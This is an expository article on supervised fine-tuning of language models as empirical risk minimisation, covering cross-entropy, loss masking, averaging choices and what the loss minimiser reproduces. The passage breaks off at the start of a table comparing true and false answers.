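# Supervised fine-tuning of language models as empirical risk minimisation: what the token-level cross-entropy loss optimises and what it cannot express

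## Language models, demonstrations and empirical risk

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a pretrained language model on example prompts, each with a response for the model to reproduce. An optimisation algorithm makes these responses more probable by adjusting the model's parameters to lower the average negative log-probability of their tokens. SFT is therefore a case of empirical risk minimisation, the statistical principle of choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on a finite sample, as a substitute for minimising the expected loss on the distribution the sample came from. Developers of chat assistants use SFT because they want useful, truthful and harmless answers. The loss measures none of these properties directly, so it matters what it does measure and how a model can still acquire them.

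### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special markers, all from a fixed vocabulary. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe a family of open Swiss models whose text vocabulary has 131,072 entries. Given the tokens so far, which form the context $c$, the network computes one real number $z_v$ for every entry $v$ in the vocabulary $V$. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

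$$p_\theta(v\mid c)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u\in V}e^{z_u}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. Because an exponential is never zero, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability.

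A program generates text by picking a token from the model's distribution, appending it to the context, computing the next distribution, and repeating. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) explains this loop to students. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so in the example above it would pick the first token about two times in three. Many systems also divide the logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate the probability on the leading tokens, and greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature goes to zero. The SFT loss depends only on the distribution, not on the decoding rule, which is applied when someone uses the model.

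### What pretraining leaves, and what a demonstration adds

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an open model pretrained on 25 trillion tokens, 20 trillion chosen for breadth and 5 trillion for quality. The task throughout is to predict the next token, and the resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. For example, a base model may continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Lambert also shows real output from Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then runs on into other politicians, an executive order and a definition of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had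 further training, gives the name and the dates of the two terms and stops.

Both models produced the right name, so in this case the model had the fact before fine-tuning, which changed the form of the answer. Some researchers have generalised from such cases to the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and only a format afterwards. Lambert rejects it because base models can learn long chains of reasoning from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and then score higher on a range of other reasoning tests. That evidence concerns reinforcement learning, so it leaves open how much SFT alone can add. The training stages have also become less distinct. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last part of base-model training, so their base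 model had seen question-and-answer text before SFT began.

A demonstration is a prompt and the response that the model learns to reproduce. A short example has the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and the response "The capital of France is Paris." Special tokens mark where the prompt ends and the response begins, and usually only the response counts towards the loss. Demonstrations range from one line to many thousands of tokens of reasoning, code and tool use.

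The demonstrator is whoever or whatever wrote the responses. Two people would answer the same prompt differently, and one person might answer it differently on two days, so it is convenient to treat the demonstrator as a probability distribution $p_D(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ given a prompt $x$. In early work, the demonstrators were people. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote responses for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. After further stages, this produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Today the demonstrator is very often another model. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million traces by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists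 a different teacher for almost every subject: Kimi K3 for mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs, and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming. NVIDIA then discarded all reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens. This changed the demonstrator again, because $p_D$ describes the text used in training, not everything the teacher wrote.

### Reward, and where SFT sits in a training pipeline

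Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error using a reward, a number that measures how good an outcome was. In Lambert's simplest example, a thermostat receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater at random and gradually settles on the switching rule that brings the most reward. For a language model, each trial is a whole response that the model writes itself, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is one number for that response. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)$, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable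 rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check. One of the programming environments for Nemotron 3.5 compiles the model's C++ code, runs it on test cases and returns 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Either kind of reward can fail to match what people want, but both rank responses, including bad ones that no demonstrator would have written.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Four published recipes are described below in these terms.

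| Model | Training after the base model, in order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SFT; reward model; RLHF | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT; DPO; RLVR | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT; long-context SFT; RLVR; DPO; alignment to a published charter | Xu and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | two-stage SFT; RLVR and RLHF together; specialist teachers; on-policy distillation | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |

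In on-policy distillation, the model writes responses and a stronger specialist model scores each token of them. All four fit the usual description, in which SFT follows pretraining and precedes preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The order of the later stages varies. Olmo 3 has preference optimisation before reinforcement learning, while Apertus has it after. SFT is not strictly necessary, and it can also follow reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues also trained an Olmo 3 variant by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1 went through a small SFT stage, reinforcement learning, SFT on about 800,000 examples, and then reinforcement learning again.

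### Risk and empirical risk

A loss function $\ell$ assigns a number to a prediction and the true answer, and larger means worse. The model class is the set of all predictors $f_\theta$ that one can obtain by varying $\theta$: all straight lines, say, or all the distributions that one network can produce with different weights. The population risk of a predictor is its expected loss on fresh examples from a distribution $P$. Nobody knows $P$, only a sample of $n$ examples from it, and so Vapnik's 1991 paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* replaces the population risk $R$ by the empirical risk $\hat R_n$, the average loss on the sample:

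$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\ell\big(y,f_\theta(x)\big),\qquad \hat R_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

If a spam filter's loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise, its population risk is the probability that it misclassifies a new message, and its empirical risk is the share of training messages it misclassifies.

If the filter errs on 1% of the training messages and on 4% of new ones, the gap between the two risks is three percentage points. For a filter fixed in advance, the law of large numbers closes the gap as the sample grows. But training picks the parameters because they do well on these examples, and some of that success is luck that will not carry over to new ones. A rich model class makes the problem worse because it contains more predictors that fit the sample by accident. If the class is too limited, the gap may be small while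 both risks are high.

The choice of loss also determines the best predictor. Vapnik (1999) notes in *Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that the regression function, which gives the average of $y$ for each $x$, minimises squared error, provided the class contains it. Squared error is the wrong loss for predicting the most common value of $y$, and no amount of data would correct that.

In SFT, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and $P$ combines a distribution of prompts with the demonstrator $p_D$. The loss is $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, which splits into a sum over tokens. Both risks therefore depend on the source of prompts and the demonstrator, and a low risk on one source is weak evidence of a low risk on another. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a compilation of public language-processing tasks with instructions,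 and separately on their own far smaller set of demonstrations. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, human raters preferred the FLAN model's answer only 29.8% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score and so dominate public datasets, made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

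### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities describe how well one distribution predicts another. Let $P$ now be a distribution over a set of outcomes, such as the possible next tokens, and $Q$ a model of it. The entropy of $P$ is its own average surprise, where the surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability. The cross-entropy is the average surprise of someone who uses the probabilities in $Q$ while the outcomes come from $P$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the difference, the extra surprise that comes from using $Q$ in place of $P$:

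$$H(P)=-\sum_v P(v)\log P(v),\qquad H(P,Q)=-\sum_v P(v)\log Q(v)$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}=H(P,Q)-H(P)$$

Suppose a demonstrator opens an answer with "Yes" 70% of the time and "Certainly" 30% of the time, and a model gives each word a probability of 50%. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.611, the cross-entropy is 0.693 and the divergence is 0.082. Improving the model can bring the cross-entropy no lower than 0.611, because the entropy comes from the demonstrator's own variability. A model that imitates the demonstrator perfectly can therefore still have a loss well above zero.

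The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the example gives 0.087. The two values are close here, but they differ greatly when one distribution gives very little probability to an outcome that is common under the other. SFT minimises the forward direction, from the demonstrator to the model, whereas the last stage of the Nemotron 3.5 recipe minimises the reverse direction, from the model to its teacher, on text the model generates.

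Training data usually contains only the one token that the demonstrator wrote, not the full distribution $P(v)$. If we treat that token as certain, the entropy is zero and the cross-entropy equals the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the observed token. In the three-token example above, the loss is 0.41 if the demonstrator wrote the first token and 2.41 if the demonstrator wrote the third.

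### Properties of answers and probabilities of text

Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, qualities that depend on more than the text of an output. Helpfulness depends on what the person asking was trying to do, which the raters had to guess because they had not written the prompts. Measuring honesty in the strict sense would require access to a model's beliefs, so the researchers measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true. Harm depends on how the text is used. A toxic sentence does damage in a customer chatbot but may be useful as training data for a toxicity filter. The team stopped asking raters whether outputs were "potentially harmful" because the question required too much speculation.

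All three depend on how a whole answer relates to something outside it, namely a person's purpose, the facts or the consequences. The SFT loss depends only on the given text and the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. If a demonstration states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, the loss on that token is 1.20. When training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is 0.11. A demonstration that correctly said "Canberra" would give the same losses at the same probabilities.

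Ouyang and colleagues called the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page differs from following instructions helpfully and safely. SFT, as Lambert points out, keeps the loss function of pretraining and changes the data and the masking. Any improvement in usefulness, truthfulness or harmlessness must therefore come from the text of the demonstrations and whatever the model generalises from them. The contractors who wrote the demonstrations had instructions to consider truthfulness and possible harm, and training on the loss can teach any behaviour their responses exhibit. However, the loss cannot represent which of two behaviours is better. The questions at issue are how this affects a trained model and how much good demonstrations can make up for it.

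In the InstructGPT work, the SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, in the sense that their loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving. The team still trained for 16 passes, because longer training improved both reward-model scores and human preference ratings, and chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score. This suggests that the difference between lowering held-out loss and producing responses people prefer matters in practice, although the dataset had only about 13,000 prompts and the size of the effect may not carry over to today's datasets of millions.

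## From a demonstration to a sum of token losses

The SFT loss follows from one statistical principle, maximum likelihood: choose the parameters under which the observed responses are most probable. Suppose the dataset contains $n$ demonstrations $(x_i,y_i)$, drawn independently. The probability that the model gives to all the responses, each given its own prompt, is then a product of $n$ factors. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. It does not move the maximum, because the logarithm always increases with its argument. A minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum, and dividing by $n$ changes only the scale:

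$$\arg\max_\theta\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\;=\;\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The right-hand side is an empirical risk in which the loss on a demonstration is $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Maximum likelihood and empirical risk minimisation are therefore the same procedure here. The prompts appear only as conditions, so making them more probable does not reduce the loss.

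### The probability of a whole response

No network could list a probability for every possible response. With the 131,072-entry vocabulary of Apertus 1.5 there are more than $10^{51}$ responses of ten tokens. Instead, the chain rule of probability combines the model's next-token distributions into the probability of the whole text. This is the autoregressive factorisation, and its logarithm is the form of the loss in both *SRFT* (2025), a paper on combining SFT with reinforcement learning, and Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*:

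$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad -\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $t$. The factorisation is exact for any distribution over texts. Each factor depends on everything before it, so the factorisation does not assume that the tokens are independent.

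Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and a response of three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and a special token that marks the end. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25.

| Target | Context | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | the prompt | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| full stop | the prompt, "Paris" | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| end of response | the prompt, "Paris", full stop | 0.25 | 1.39 |
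| whole response | the prompt | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Loss is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The probabilities multiply to 0.1, and the losses add up to 2.30, which equals $-\ln 0.1$. Sums are also easier for a computer to handle. A response of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a probability of about $10^{-301}$, which the number formats common in training would round to zero, but its loss is only 693 nats.

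More than half of the loss in the example comes from the end token. A demonstration can teach a base model to stop after its answer only if the loss includes the prediction of this token. The end token also makes each complete response a separate outcome, so the probabilities of all finite responses can sum to one. Without it, "Paris" would have a probability of 0.5 and "Paris." a probability of 0.4, but these outcomes would overlap, because every text that begins with "Paris." also begins with "Paris".

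Developers differ in how they mark the end of a response. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the open Tülu 3 models, compares five chat templates, the fixed patterns of markers around each turn. The template that ended the assistant's messages with an end-of-sequence token instead of a line break had the highest average score, 53.0. The researchers chose a simpler template that scored 52.8, to stay consistent with later training stages. The gap is probably noise, because changing only the random seed moved the score of their final 8-billion-parameter SFT model between 59.8 and 60.1.

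### Teacher forcing

In the second row of the table, the context contains "Paris" because the demonstrator wrote it. If the model had sampled its own first token, it would have written something else half the time. During training, the model instead predicts every token from the demonstrator's preceding tokens. This is called teacher forcing.

Teacher forcing makes SFT computationally efficient. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can compute all the predictions in parallel in a single pass over the prompt and response, with each position blocked from using later tokens, whereas generation needs a new step for every token. The loss is also a smooth function of the parameters for a fixed set of contexts, so ordinary gradient descent applies.

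The loss covers only contexts that the demonstrator produced, so it does not measure how the model continues after its own mistakes. Reweighting tokens does not remove this limit. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) considers methods that weight tokens by, for example, the model's current probabilities for them, and notes that the contexts remain teacher-forced under all of these methods.

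### Which tokens count

Prompt and response enter the network as one sequence $s$ of length $L$, so the training code needs a list of the predictions that count. The loss mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest:

$$\ell(x,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{L}m_t\,\log p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})$$

*Aegis* (2025), a paper on finding errors in multi-agent AI systems, includes a binary mask of this kind in its formula to keep the response tokens. A zero in the mask removes a token as a target but leaves it in the context. In the fine-tuning recipe of *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), for instance, prompt tokens serve only as context, and the last target is the end-of-document token.

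A conversation with several turns can be masked in more than one sensible way. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil-first model, includes all the assistant's turns in the loss. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026), which concerns the memory needs of an optimiser, includes only the final reply in its experiments. *SPECTRUM* (2026), which describes a method for training a model on generated completions, includes the prompt tokens as well. Its loss weights depend only on length, so whether a completion is correct does not affect its weight.

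An experiment in *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) shows how much the mask affects what a model learns. The researchers changed one digit in the final answer of correct solutions to mathematics problems, written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to make each answer wrong. They made two small updates on 128 such solutions under different masks. Training on the complete corrupted solutions raised the log-probability of the wrong endings by 0.080 nats and lowered the loss on the reasoning before the answer in new problems by 0.0047 nats per token. Training on intact solutions lowered the loss on new reasoning by the same amount. When the mask removed the part containing the answer, nearly all of this improvement remained (0.0045), and the wrong endings became slightly less probable. Training only on that part raised their log-probability by 0.181 nats and did not measurably improve the reasoning.

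These effects are tiny, as expected after two updates, but the pattern is clear. SFT taught the useful reasoning and the false answer together, and a mask could separate them. The researchers knew which tokens to mask because they had planted the errors themselves, since the loss does not identify which digits are wrong.

### What counts as one sample

A dataset of 10,000 demonstrations provides 10,000 independent draws, even if it contains ten million tokens. The argument that average loss on a sample approaches expected loss applies to independent draws. Tokens within a response are not independent because they share a prompt, a topic, a style and often an error. Once a solution has a wrong intermediate result, many later tokens repeat or build on it.

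Suppose that 100 responses have 100 tokens each, and that the losses of any two tokens in the same response have a correlation of 0.1. The 10,000 tokens then estimate the average loss about as precisely as 920 independent tokens would, according to a formula from survey statistics. At a correlation of 1, the equivalent number of independent tokens would be 100, the number of responses.

Demonstrations can also depend on one another. To make customer-service data for *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA simulated 16 conversations for every scenario, dropped the scenarios in which all 16 succeeded or all failed, and kept successful conversations from the rest. This produced 279,116 conversations in 838 domains. Several conversations can share a customer, a problem and a company policy, so together they contain less information than the same number of independent conversations. Holding out random conversations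 to estimate the risk would therefore underestimate it for new scenarios, because the training set would contain conversations closely related to the test ones.

### Averaging is a choice of risk

The derivation above sums the loss over the tokens in each response, then averages over demonstrations. Much training code instead divides the summed loss by the total number of response tokens. On a fixed dataset this changes only the scale, by a factor equal to the mean response length, so the best parameters stay the same. Averaging within each response and then across responses changes the objective, because it divides each demonstration's loss by the length of its response.

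*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for images and text, has a formula that covers both averages and everything between them. For a response $i$ with $T_i$ counted tokens and token losses $\ell_{i,t}$,

$$\mathcal L_\alpha=\sum_i\frac{T_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j T_j^{\alpha}}\;\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t}$$

This is the token average when $\alpha=1$ and the response average when $\alpha=0$. Its developers used the token average for shorter contexts. For contexts of 256,000 tokens they used $\alpha=\tfrac12$, so that very long examples would count more than short ones without dominating. For a batch with one response of 2 tokens and one of 8, the weights are as follows:

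| Average | Each token of the short response | Each token of the long response | Total for the short response | Total for the long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ($\alpha=1$) | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Square root ($\alpha=\tfrac12$) | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Response ($\alpha=0$) | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the response average, a token in the short response counts four times as much as one in the long response. Suppose both are answers to the same prompt and the demonstrator writes each half the time. Dividing each answer's total loss by its length weights the short and long answers 4 to 1, or 80% to 20%. The loss is then the same, up to scale, as the ordinary loss for a demonstrator who writes the short answer 80% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution matches that demonstrator's, so a perfectly trained model would give the short answer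 with probability 0.8.

Results in practice are consistent with this arithmetic. According to Muennighoff, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, the response average can help on multiple-choice tasks but makes models write short responses, while the token average usually leads to longer ones. They add that evaluations of open-ended writing are known to favour length, so a better score under the token average need not mean better answers.

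Teams have chosen between the token average and the response average according to the outputs they wanted. *LongWriter* (2024), on texts of more than 10,000 words, found that the response average gave worse results on long outputs and used the token average. *LongAlign* (2024), on long inputs, describes the opposite choice, with each token weighted by one over the length of its response. In *MusTBench* (2026), on questions about music, the answers range from a single letter to a paragraph of description. Its objective averages within each answer and then weights every question type in the batch equally, because a token average would have overemphasised the descriptions.

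With a single stage of SFT, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super became markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. NVIDIA therefore used two stages. The first averaged the loss over tokens, which NVIDIA credits with strong reasoning. The second averaged it per conversation, and performance on the short-output tasks recovered. The second stage also had longer sequences, a smaller batch and added long-context data, so the published account does not isolate the effect of the averaging.

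Reported losses also depend on how the loss is averaged. Lambert's textbook gives an example with two sequences, one with 5 tokens and a mean loss of 2.8, the other with 10 tokens and a mean loss of 1.9. Averaging over responses gives 2.35, while averaging over tokens gives 2.2. The example comes from reinforcement learning, but the arithmetic is the same for supervised fine-tuning, so loss values from two codebases are comparable only if both average in the same way.

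### When the code computes a different average

Developers sometimes change the average by accident. The batch of demonstrations used for each update is often too large for one processor's memory, so the code splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each and adds the gradients up, which is called gradient accumulation. Suppose the code takes the mean loss within each micro-batch and then the mean of those means. If the 2-token and the 8-token response fall into separate micro-batches, their tokens get weights of 1/4 and 1/16 instead of 1/10 each, and the intended token average becomes a response average. The same thing happens when several processors each compute a mean and the system averages the results.

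*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to pretraining code, where developers pack text so that every micro-batch has the same number of counted tokens and the mean of means is correct. In SFT the lengths vary, so the error affects almost every step. The researchers found it in the training frameworks OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory and in early versions of a third, verl.

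They measured its effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. They trained each configuration three times and averaged the results over six benchmarks. Their OpenRLHF setup had a second error, which passed only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimiser.

| Configuration | Average score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
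| Both errors present | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimiser corrected | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 | 0.2 |

Correcting the average raised the score by 0.8 points on its own and by 0.6 points after the optimiser fix. With three runs each, this is only weak evidence of a small benefit. The optimiser error lowered the score by about five points. The averaging error had a clearer effect on the training curves, making the recorded loss fluctuate strongly. Limozin and colleagues corrected it by summing the token losses and the token counts across all processors before dividing.

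The Tülu 3 team had run into the same problem in 2024, when models trained with their own codebase, Open-Instruct, performed worse than models they trained elsewhere. They removed the denominator and minimised the sum of the token losses. This weights all tokens equally however the code splits the batch, but it makes the gradient much larger and so needs a different learning rate. In trials on an older dataset, a summed loss with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ worked best. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), Open-Instruct still sums by default.

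Even a correct token average over each batch differs slightly from an average over the whole dataset. A token's loss has a coefficient of 1/1,000 in a batch with 1,000 counted tokens, but 1/4,000 in a batch with 4,000. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of models for speech tokens, compares this with dividing by a fixed number, which gives every token the same coefficient in every batch. It also notes that these coefficients do not directly determine the size of parameter changes, because AdamW, a common optimiser, rescales gradients using their recent history.

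A long response increases its own denominator, which shifts the target towards short responses. *A Model Can Help Itself* proves that, when responses are drawn independently, the loss averaged over random batches is that of a demonstrator who favours shorter responses, unless the denominator is constant or all lengths are equal. In the earlier example, where the demonstrator gives 2-token and 8-token answers equally often, a batch of one response shifts the target for the short answer from 50% to 80%. If the rest of the batch always contains 100 tokens, the weights are 1/102 and 1/108 and the target is 51.4%, and in large batches the effect is negligible.

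### Counting the prompt as well

If the mask is 1 everywhere, the loss on a demonstration has two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(x,y)=-\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The first part trains the model to write prompts, which an assistant doesn't need to do. But both parts adjust the same parameters, so training on prompts can also change the responses. Three groups of researchers have tested whether this helps.

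Shi and colleagues call the practice instruction modelling. They included all tokens in the loss except the template's fixed markers, and compared this with the usual mask on seven small datasets, mainly using Llama 2 7B. They report the mean score on 18 standard language tasks and the win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Four of the datasets show the range of results.

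| Dataset (examples) | Win rate, prompt masked | Win rate, prompt counted | Task mean, prompt masked | Task mean, prompt counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA (1,030) | 33.06 | 32.94 | 48.79 | 49.60 |
| Alpagasus Dolly (9,229) | 21.54 | 30.77 | 45.54 | 48.00 |
| Less MMLU Chat (13,533) | 4.42 | 9.78 | 47.18 | 47.84 |
| Less BBH ICL (13,533) | 36.20 | 44.15 | 48.28 | 49.15 |

The gains were largest where prompts were long and responses short, and where there were few examples. Shi and colleagues attribute them to less overfitting. On LIMA, counting the prompts raised the loss on the training responses from 1.37 to 1.45 but lowered the loss on another dataset's responses from 1.32 to 1.17. The task scores fit that explanation. Every model trained with masked prompts had a mean score below the base model's 49.32, so counting the prompts mostly reduced the damage done by fine-tuning. On a group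 of tests for truthfulness, toxicity and ethics, however, scores rose for four of the seven datasets and fell for three.

Prompt tokens can also have a fractional weight. OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered such a setting, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten weights from 0 to 1 on two Llama models and three versions of the Alpaca dataset. They scored each of the 60 training runs on thirteen benchmarks. Responses were on average 0.08 times as long as the prompts in one version, and 3.27 and 7.83 times as long in the others. They found a significant relationship between the weight and benchmark scores only with the short responses, an inverted U with its predicted peak at a weight of 0.242. The statistical model did not fit properly for the other two versions, so the evidence that the weight has no effect there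 is weak.

The best weight also depended on the test. Small weights worked best on multiple-choice questions and several short-answer tasks, with gains under two percentage points, while weights near 1 worked best on long written answers, with a gain of around twenty points. OpenAI had said the setting could stabilise training, but Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that small weights made the training loss less stable. They favour regularisation as the explanation.

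Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the three studies, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They varied the loss weights of prompt and response tokens separately in steps of 0.2 and trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets. The usual setting, 0 for prompts and 1 for responses, never had the best average score over five benchmarks. The best setting for each combination of model and dataset beat it by 6.55% on average.

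That figure is probably higher than what a developer would gain. The researchers picked the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks that they used to report the gain, and the highest of 35 noisy scores will usually exceed any given one even if the weights make no difference. Six of the fifteen combinations, each with a gain above 10%, account for most of the average. When the prompt weight is zero, the response weight only multiplies the whole loss by a constant, which leaves the best parameters unchanged, so differences among those runs must come from the optimisation or from chance. A prompt weight above zero was best in 43 of the 75 cases when results were broken down by benchmark, which is some evidence that it helps, though not in every case.

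In all three studies, the researchers compared the settings by benchmark scores or a judge model's preferences. They could not have used the training loss, because each setting defines a different loss, so a lower value does not mean a better setting.

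## The distribution that minimises the loss

Once a developer has fixed the mask and the averaging, the expected loss has a definite minimum, and a short calculation shows which distribution attains it. Take the loss summed over the response tokens, with the demonstrator $p_D$ writing the responses. For a given prompt $x$, add and subtract $\log p_D(y\mid x)$ inside the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_D}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_D}\big[-\log p_D(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{entropy of }p_D}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_D}\left[\log\frac{p_D(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_D\,\|\,p_\theta)}$$

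The entropy does not depend on the model's parameters, so training can reduce only the divergence, which is never negative. This follows from the inequality $\log u\le u-1$, which is an equality only at $u=1$. Summing over the responses that the demonstrator can write,

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_D\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_y p_D\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_D}\;\le\;\sum_y p_D\left(\frac{p_\theta}{p_D}-1\right)=\sum_y p_\theta-1\;\le\;0$$

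The divergence is therefore zero only if the model gives every response the same probability as the demonstrator. Averaging over prompts does not change the argument. With unlimited data and a model class that contains the demonstrator, the minimiser is the demonstrator's distribution on every prompt that the source can produce. It reproduces the demonstrator's spelling habits, refusals and factual errors in their original proportions.

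The same holds token by token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) uses the chain rule to split the divergence into one next-token divergence per position, each averaged over the prefixes that occur in the data. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) derives the SFT loss as forward KL minimisation for both single tokens and whole responses.

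### The entropy floor

The expected loss cannot fall below the demonstrator's entropy, because a model cannot assign probability 1 to two different responses to the same prompt. If half the demonstrators recommend one good novel and half recommend another, every model has an expected loss of at least 0.693 nats.

On a finite training set, however, the loss can come close to zero, because most prompts occur once, with one response, and a large enough network can memorise the pairs. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the training target at each position as one-hot, meaning 1 for the observed token and 0 for all others, although the observed token is rarely the only valid continuation. The targets reflect the demonstrator's full distribution only when many of them are averaged over repeated or similar prompts.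 A model that fitted each target exactly would recommend one novel with certainty and have a very high loss on held-out demonstrations that recommend the other.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs of such narrowing in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. After three passes over a dataset of model-written answers, Llama-3.1-8B's output distribution had an entropy of 0.42 with the ordinary loss and 0.76 with a loss they designed to preserve diversity. The ordinary loss therefore produced less diverse output, but it did not necessarily imitate the demonstrators less well, since their own entropy could be closer to either figure.

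Nobody knows the floor for a real dataset, so a held-out loss of 0.9 nats could come from perfect imitation of a varied demonstrator or from poor imitation of a consistent one. Comparing two models on the same held-out data avoids this problem, because the floor cancels and the difference in loss estimates the difference in divergence. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) offers another check. It calls a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own generations equals its log loss on real text. The exact minimiser passes this check, but other models can too. In the earlier example of "Yes" and "Certainly", the model that gives each word 50% passes because its entropy and loss are both 0.693.

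### A true answer and a false one

Suppose that 70% of demonstrators answer a factual question with the true answer A and 30% with the false answer B. As with "Yes" and "Certainly", the minimiser matches these frequencies, so it gives B 30% of the time, at an expected loss of 0.61 nats. A model that gives A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01 is more truthful, but its expected loss is higher, at $0.7\times0.01+0.3\times4.61=1.39$ nats.

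| Probability of A | Expected loss (nats) | Divergence from the demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
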